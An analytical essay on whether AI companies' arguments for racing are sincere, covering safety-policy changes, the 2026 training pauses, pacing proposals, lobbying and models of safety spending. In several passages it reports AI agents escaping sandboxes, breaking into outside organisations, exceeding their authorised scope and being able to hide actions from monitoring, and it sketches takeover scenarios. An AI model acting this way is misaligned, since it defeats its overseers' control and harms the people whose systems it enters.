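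Safety researchers also need time with each generation of AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to use each generation before a stronger one replaces it. They borrow a simple framework from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, in which a developer stays safe as long as its systems are no more capable than it knows how to handle. Tests can show when a developer is about to exceed that limit, but they help only if the developer is able to stop. Much safety research consists of such tests, so a developer that competes too hard to act on them loses much of the benefit that justified joining the race.

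### How much speed an entrant adds

The fifth premise is the hardest to check, since nobody can observe the AI industry without Anthropic in it. In Gan's race model, a fourth developer makes catastrophe more likely, while a fifth adds almost no further risk. If that pattern is right, a newcomer does the most harm when the field is small, and Anthropic joined when it had few serious competitors.

Anthropic's restraint with Claude in 2022 is some evidence that it tried not to speed up the race, but it is now a leading competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models in September 2026 as they competed for customers, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

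A developer can also help rivals without meaning to. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach only level two or three, while keeping out the most capable states requires level five. A state could steal a model, and a rival could train its own on a public model's answers. Rivals gain more in these ways when the careful developer's systems are more advanced. Amodei asks for laws that would make developers protect their models better.

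Demonstrations of what AI can do may both lower and raise the risk. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI is now a tool of national strategic importance. He says this kind of evidence has made policymakers more willing to regulate. It could just as easily convince a general in Beijing or Washington that his country must not fall behind. Anthropic could take credit for the first effect and overlook the second, because officials are likely to tell the company when they support a new safety law, while generals are unlikely to tell it when they order a larger AI programme.

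### Employees who stay and employees who resign

Individual researchers use the same argument. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more. He said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk (SMARTmania). Christiano reasoned similarly when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit side to reduce the danger. In the same announcement, he warned that "most people could die" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

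To judge her effect on the risk, an employee has to compare herself with her replacement. Suppose a safety researcher's work would lower the risk by 0.010 percentage points, and her replacement's would lower it by 0.008. The difference of 0.002 points amounts to 160,000 expected lives. However, her presence may also make the company more attractive to recruits and more reassuring to regulators. If that adds 0.003 points of risk, she does more harm than good. A contributor to the forum discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* (2024) had a similar concern when urging others not to promote the laboratories as places to improve safety, so that idealistic people would hesitate to join.

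Whether taking part lowers the risk also depends on the type of work. Coxon did research on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its knowledge and ability, so his work mainly made models more capable. Hubinger works on alignment. Both take the risk of extinction very seriously, and the counterfactual argument could support both Coxon's decision to resign and Hubinger's decision to stay. Critics who treat resignation as the test of sincerity overlook this. Leaving can also draw attention to the risk, as Coxon's post did when it reached a huge audience, so someone who stays should take into account the warning she could have given by leaving.

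People who left AI companies give less encouraging accounts of influence from within, though they have a choice to justify, as do those who stayed. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher, told Palisade that before she left OpenAI in 2024 it was becoming harder to shape the technology's direction. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the US military, which he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He told Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that the people best known inside Google for caring about AI ethics largely did not act. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

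Palisade's interviews cannot show which group is more typical. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found its subjects through personal contacts, admits that safety teams are overrepresented, and had published only 12 of its 22 interviews. Ladish is the only one of the twelve who worked at Anthropic. Those who stay also have an interest in believing that they help. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to distrust her because the laboratory pays her.

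The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, someone more zealous will take it. Accepting would slow the research, so it has the better consequences. Williams thought many people would doubt that this makes accepting right, because comparing consequences gives no special weight to what George himself would be doing. Similarly, an AI developer that removes 3 points of risk and adds 2 makes the world safer on balance, but if the risk it added leads to a catastrophe, it will have helped cause it.

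### How every participant can believe it

Several developers may each think they are more careful than the others. They cannot all be right overall, but they may judge themselves by different measures, such as published research, security or how slowly they release models, and each may be right about its own strength.

Honest mistakes also make it more likely that someone will enter the race. Suppose a new developer would raise the risk by 1 percentage point, and five groups of founders estimate this effect independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each group has a 31 percent chance of concluding that it would lower the risk. If every group that concludes this starts a company, the chance of at least one new company is 84 percent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic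 of several well-meaning actors decides for everybody because any one of them can go ahead alone.

Developers can together create a risk even if none of them makes a mistake and each is right to say that its own participation reduces that risk. The table shows the risk in a hypothetical case with four identical developers, depending on how many of them take part.

| Developers in the race | Total risk | Change made by the last one to join |
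|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | |
| 1 | 15% | +15 points |
| 2 | 23% | +8 points |
| 3 | 25% | +2 points |
| 4 | 24% | −1 point |

By the time the fourth developer joins, the race is already close to full speed, so the newcomer's safety methods lower the risk more than the extra competition raises it. Since the four are identical, any of them can truthfully say that the risk would rise from 24 to 25 percent if it left, but together they are responsible for the whole 24 percent. If two left, the risk would fall to 23 percent, and if three left, it would fall to 15. Amodei would object that the row with no developers is not a real option, because other countries would fill the gap. That may be true, but the developers could still lower the risk by agreeing that two or three of them would stop.

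A developer can also slow down without leaving the race. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half. He told Reuters that companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem" and should just slow down, The Jerusalem Post reports. A developer that cut back its capability research but kept publishing its safety methods would add less competition and might keep most of the benefit of taking part. Heck's claim about second place implies that it would not keep that benefit, because a company that falls behind loses its influence over the others. If she is wrong, the counterfactual argument can justify staying in the race but not moving as fast as the company does.

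## What developers did when they could slow down or back binding rules

A company that races to build AI only because its rivals do, or to make the outcome safer, should want the race to be slower. When it gets the chance, it should slow down or welcome rules that slow everyone. Frontier developers had several such chances in 2026, and how they used them is better evidence of what they believe than the fact that they build AI.

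### What a sincere developer would do

A developer that means either defence should do four things:

1. Support rules that bind every rival. In the two-developer race, an enforced speed limit left both sides better off.
2. Hold back when it is well ahead, or when holding back costs little. Fear of being overtaken can't justify speed when nobody is about to overtake.
3. Keep its commitments under pressure. Rivals have no reason to match a promise of restraint that they expect the developer to drop.
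4. Speak candidly about the risk. A developer that wants lawmakers to slow the whole industry has to tell them why.

The same game shows how much of its chance of winning a leader should be willing to give up for a better chance of survival. Suppose the leader is sure to win the prize of 20, values survival at 100 and has an 80 percent chance of surviving. Its expected payoff is 0.80 × 120 = 96. A pause that adds one percentage point to the chance of survival but takes q off the chance of winning has an expected payoff of 0.81 × (100 + 20(1 − q)), which is more than 96 as long as q is below about 7 percentage points. A leader that refuses such a pause must think that it would add less than one point to the chance of survival, or that rivals are close enough for it to reduce the chance of winning by more than about 7 points.

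A company that cares only about profit would do some of these things too. A market leader gains from rules that stop rivals from catching up, a company whose AI agents have broken into other firms' servers has reason to fear lawsuits, and a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff. A developer's actions can distinguish concern about catastrophe from pursuit of profit only where restraint or regulation costs the developer more than it can expect to earn back.

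### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known commitment of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If its safeguards fell behind, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The commitment applied regardless of what rival developers did.

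The company dropped it on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains three narrower promises that depend on competitors:

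- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
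- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead.

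None of the three promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind. That is the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, since leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader in that situation gives up nearly all its precautions.

Anthropic's explanation is a version of the race argument. It writes that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had passed a threshold, that politicians had turned from safety to competitiveness, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, for example, had concluded that security against the most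 capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy. In the two-developer game, a developer whose rival races does worse by going slowly than by racing too, so a self-interested developer would not promise to go slowly unconditionally. A promise to go slowly if the rival does too is more sensible, and Anthropic's pledge to match careful competitors is close to that.

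But Anthropic gave up the old promise before any pressure had tested it, so we can't know whether the company would have kept it. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals moved on, "has not yet arisen". It already had rivals when it made the promise, so competition should not have been a surprise. A staff member who pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post, that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The same post admits that outsiders could easily think the company had committed itself irrevocably, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Some recruits and customers may have chosen Anthropic partly because of the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, because the abandoned commitments included one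 not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

In April 2025, OpenAI had added a similar escape clause to its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. The clause allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic kept other parts of its policy. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons, as it had said it would, and it has kept them in place. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it, and in November it chose to pause.

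### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work more than once during the year.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release; its largest planned training run | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox, or sealed test environment | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
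| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations; its riskier training environments | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Indefinite |
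| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new advanced models | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

Heath (2026) reported the August pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and OpenAI gave the dates of the pause in a later post, *Path to Astra*. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic described its summer measures in a post of 31 August.

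Every stop before November followed an escape, a break-in or a failed test. The September pause was the broadest, and OpenAI used it for real safety work, setting teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

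However, OpenAI itself decided that it had done enough. On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

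These stops fit commercial motives as well as they fit the claim that developers would rather be careful. The danger was plain, and a delay of 11 days is short even compared with a lead of a few months. But a company whose agents attack strangers' computers also faces lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, and would stop to repair its systems even if nobody there had thought about extinction. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, because the company gave up sales of a model it had already planned to release, but there was a commercial reason for that too, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product to sell to businesses.

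Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as one of several voluntary measures. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Over the weekend, industry insiders had circulated rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought them overblown.

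If Amodei's account is right, this was the only one of the five stops prompted by a forecast rather than an accident or failed test. Besides accepting the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff, including senior leaders, to alignment and security. It had already moved dozens of others, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft and fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws.

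A six-week pause uses up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Amodei estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the same pause uses up only an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The fear that China would get ahead is not a sufficient reason to rule out a pause of this length, or a second one.

The delay may have cost Anthropic's owners nothing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei's phrase "costly delays", but the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, a gain of roughly $90 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. Amodei could not have counted on this, so it does not show that he acted for the share price, but it makes the delay weaker evidence of a willingness to lose money. He also announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading,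 when the company already had the money from the share sale.

Anthropic asks the industry to do more than it will do alone. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. The race argument implies such a gap, because a developer can accept more restraint when its rivals share it. If Anthropic later opposed a law requiring the longer wait, that would be strong evidence against its sincerity.

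Many people who fear AI catastrophe were unconvinced by Anthropic's record even before the delay. Days before the company's market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable successors. Some safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If they are right, Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals, and one premise of the case for taking part is false.

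### Calls for a common pace

A developer loses less by holding back if its competitors do too, and people in the industry began asking for this kind of shared restraint in the summer. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees to the US government, is evidence of what its signatories believe, but it is little evidence of what their employers believe, and the employers decide how fast to train.

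Two months later, in September, a chief executive made a similar demand. Amodei had called substantially slowing AI untenable in January, but he now wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons for the change: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents with greater abilities could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

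He also explained why he had not wanted to slow down earlier. He said the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them for alignment was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that had always intended to slow down near the dangerous stage could have given this explanation, but so could one that found a new reason to put it off each year, so what the developer did next matters more.

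The essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a permanent team of outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether the developer kept its safety promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where this is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and left the other two to agreement with others.

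This is close to the enforceable rule that a developer racing only reluctantly should want. The evaluators could also make the rule easier to keep, because Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models. An evaluator inside a rival's laboratory could notice that the rival was speeding up development before the product appeared.

But a common pace also benefits the leading developer. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing its share sale while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The race argument predicts restraint by a leader, so we can't tell from the proposal whether concern about catastrophe or commercial interest motivated it. Proposing a rule that let rivals catch up while Anthropic waited would be better evidence of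 concern, but Amodei has not done so. He says pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding them would not slow the most dangerous part of the race, since a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg implied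 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of its Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His answer is at least consistent with his stated views, since he has not warned of extinction as the others have.

The promise about evaluators has been only partly kept. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House Accord encouraged similar arrangements elsewhere. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits the companies with letting evaluators in but says they have withheld the full access of an employee to protect trade secrets. That is a commercial reason for withholding part of a safety commitment made less than three months earlier.

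### Bills and election money

Public support for a common pace costs an executive little. Backing a particular bill can cost more, because it might pass.

In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and let the state sue them if they didn't. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, got much of what it wanted, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

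In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. A developer that fears its rivals could sincerely prefer a national law, but voluntary cooperation doesn't bind rivals, so it doesn't help a company that says it can't slow down because of them. OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, which Reuters reported, fits that argument much better. But it came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, when tougher rules already looked more likely.

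Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's successor bill, in September 2025. That law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic already published such a plan, so the law required its rivals to do what Anthropic was doing anyway. Its support is equally consistent with concern about the risk and with commercial interest.

The two companies differed more sharply over liability. In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for mass deaths or huge financial damage if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed it. Liability is one of the few existing rules that could make all of a developer's rivals more careful, so OpenAI's support for the bill is hard to reconcile with Altman's claim that companies must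 take none of the risk. Still, a developer that takes a 10 percent risk of catastrophe seriously might want protection from lawsuits.

Amodei went further in his November essay. He wants regulators to have the power to block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and says that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from liability. These rules would bind Anthropic as tightly as any other developer. But Trump had already rejected a slowdown, so Amodei risked little by asking for strict laws that were unlikely to pass soon.

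Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, backed opposing sides on AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei helped fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter oversight. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules, spent at least $54 million. Both figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

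*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes OpenAI as a backer of the groups trying to block state AI rules. Other accounts name mostly individuals and investment firms as donors, along with the AI search company Perplexity, but not OpenAI itself. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million to Leading the Future, and that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Brockman's gifts are evidence of his own position, and of OpenAI's only as far as he speaks for the company. He also backed out of a further $25 million donation in September, according to a New York Times report relayed by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

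The networks backed opposite sides in a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. He lost by 35 percent to 39, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Trying to defeat a politician who has passed a binding safety law is the opposite of what the race argument predicts, unless the donors thought his law would not slow their rivals. Anthropic's support for him fits the prediction, and it cost the company money and made it enemies in its own industry.

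Musk has put the chance that AI destroys the world as high as 20 percent. He spent more than $445 million on the elections as a whole, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined, so he could have made AI regulation the best-funded cause of the year.

By the autumn, supporting regulation had also become popular. In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32 percent did not. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the AI super PACs changed tactics as both parties' voters turned against them. Anthropic's support for state laws in 2025 is therefore better evidence of conviction than anything a company said in favour of regulation after September 2026.

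### Candour, and a pause that binds everyone

Anthropic and OpenAI have become fairly open about what their models do wrong. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and shows the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Both disclosures reflect badly on the companies, although organisations whose systems were broken into might have found out anyway. OpenAI was slower to disclose that it had resumed training. It announced this on 23 October, three weeks after the restart.

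They are less open about catastrophe. Anthropic gave investors a milder account of the danger than Hubinger had given the public, and Amodei's November essay is milder than his earlier statements. In the essay, he objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it very small.

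He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but he could still give one probability for a world in which developers carry on as they are and another for a world that adopts his proposals. Lawmakers could then see how much he thinks the proposals would reduce the risk. Christiano has come close to this with his estimate for a world in which laboratories build as fast as they can.

Amodei also doesn't say how much his case depends on rivals. He gives three reasons against stopping AI development: authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz, following a request from the blogger Scott Alexander, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states but not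 the other two reasons. If Amodei would still refuse it, then rivals are not his only reason for building AI, and he has to defend the gamble on its benefits to the people who never agreed to take it.

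## What spending on AI safety implies about the probability of catastrophe

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent can pay for research to reduce it without waiting for rivals to agree on a common pace of development. Philanthropists expect to give a little under $2 billion for AI safety in 2026, while Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 share sale. Economists estimate that a society should pay more than a hundred times the philanthropic total to avoid such a risk. Critics conclude that the people who control the money do not believe the stated probabilities, but this follows only if more money would reduce the risk by a useful amount, and nobody has measured whether it would.

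### Who pays for safety research

Charitable giving is the easiest part of AI safety spending to count. The table uses figures as of 1 November 2026 from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list kept by the grantmaking platform Manifund.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
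| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Sum of the rows | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The sums include some money twice because some of these funders give to one another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. The sums also cover more than research into controlling AI. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biological defence and AI's effects on young people, and the foundation had not published a list of its grants by 1 November. Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gives a narrower count of its own funding. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and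 Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

Governments' spending is harder to add up. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, but companies and charities, including Anthropic and OpenAI, provide part of the money. In the United States, two federal research agencies jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on controlling and understanding AI.

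Manifund's table of philanthropic funding leaves out developers' own safety teams, which may well cost more than everything in the table. Even with full access to a company's accounts, it would be hard to separate safety research from product development, because a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The table also leaves out computing power that Nvidia has promised to outside researchers over five years, which the company values at $250 million.

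Safety spending has grown quickly from almost nothing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026) cites an estimate that it was about $50 million in 2020, when companies were already spending billions on making AI more capable. The philanthropic total for 2026 is 37 times that, but it is only about 0.006 percent of American GDP and far less than 1 percent of the hundreds of billions of dollars that large technology companies plan to invest in data centres.

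### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's task was to prevent AI from causing "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", as quoted by Tech Brew. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

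Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips it needed, even though the team never came close to using 20 percent. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. A team with 1 to 2 percent received at most a tenth of what it was due on the first reading, and between a fifth and two-fifths on the second. The promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so under either reading it would have shrunk as a share of the total as OpenAI bought more. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it had always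 meant the computing power for safety work across the whole company. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which presented the computing power and the new team together.

If the sources are right, OpenAI's leaders judged that the chips were more valuable elsewhere. They may have thought the risk was small, doubted that this team could reduce it, or feared falling behind rivals, so the episode is better evidence of their priorities than of how likely they thought a catastrophe was. But they can't claim that nobody had a use for the chips, because the researchers were asking for them.

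### What avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth

Judging whether any of these sums is too small requires an estimate of the right amount, which Jones tried to provide in a 2025 working paper. He had earlier modeled whether society should build AI at all. In this paper, he assumes that someone will build it and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person. That is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But people would be paying to protect all their remaining decades, and they could spread the cost over 20 years, at $5,000 a year, or roughly 6 percent of GDP.

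Jones compares such a figure with the cost of the Covid-19 pandemic to make it seem less outlandish. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by limiting their own economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. A more important difference for inferring beliefs from spending is that people who stayed home in 2020 immediately lowered their own risk, while nobody can buy private protection from extinction.

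The $100,000 is the price of removing the risk completely. What society should actually spend depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and Jones's model includes this. People divide their income between consumption and safety, and spending more on safety lowers the chance that everyone dies at the end of the period. At the best division,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Average consumption is $56,000, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. With a risk of 1 percent and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

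For his main results, Jones assumes that half of the 1 percent risk cannot be removed, that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest, and that society has ten years to act. The best choice in his model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best level of spending falls to 8.3 percent if the starting risk is 0.5 percent, or if a life is worth only $5 million. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

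Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the starting risk from 0 to 2 percent and the share of it that spending could eliminate from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

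These results seem inconsistent with Jones's starting value of $100,000 per percentage point of risk. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at that value. The inconsistency seems to come from the units, because the model counts ten years of income as 1 but measures the value of a life in single years of consumption. If both are measured in years, the best amount to spend under his main assumptions is zero for a 1 percent risk and 15.8 percent of GDP for a 10 percent risk. The share of simulations that justify spending 1 percent of GDP would also shrink.

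The correction weakens Jones's claim that even a small risk justifies vast spending, but it does much less to reconcile the larger risk estimates with current spending. By Jones's method, a planner who accepted Amodei's lowest figure, 10 percent, should still spend more than a seventh of the economy on safety. Even 1 percent of American GDP would be about $290 billion a year, more than 150 times what philanthropists expect to give in 2026.

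### A planner who can refuse the technology

Growiec and Prettner ask what a planner acting for all humanity would tolerate, and what the same planner would pay. They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps. Someone builds AI that can do all economically valuable work (with probability p₁), it takes over the important decisions (p₂), and its goals are either wrong from the start (p₃) or right at first but impossible to correct when circumstances change (p₄). The total is

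p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone who has no idea how likely any of the steps is, and so gives each a probability of one half, gets a total of about 19 percent. Very different views can produce the same total. For example, one person may think that AI will certainly take over but will probably be friendly, while another thinks that AI is unlikely to take over but would probably be unfriendly if it did.

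In the main case, a successful takeover raises economic growth from 1.75 percent a year to 30 percent, and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but came later, the planner would build the AI only if humanity had at least 196 years first. If the immediate risk were 0.003 percent, the planner would accept at most a 1.2 percent chance of an AI that nobody can correct and that would kill everyone after 50 years. If the risk kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would never build the AI.

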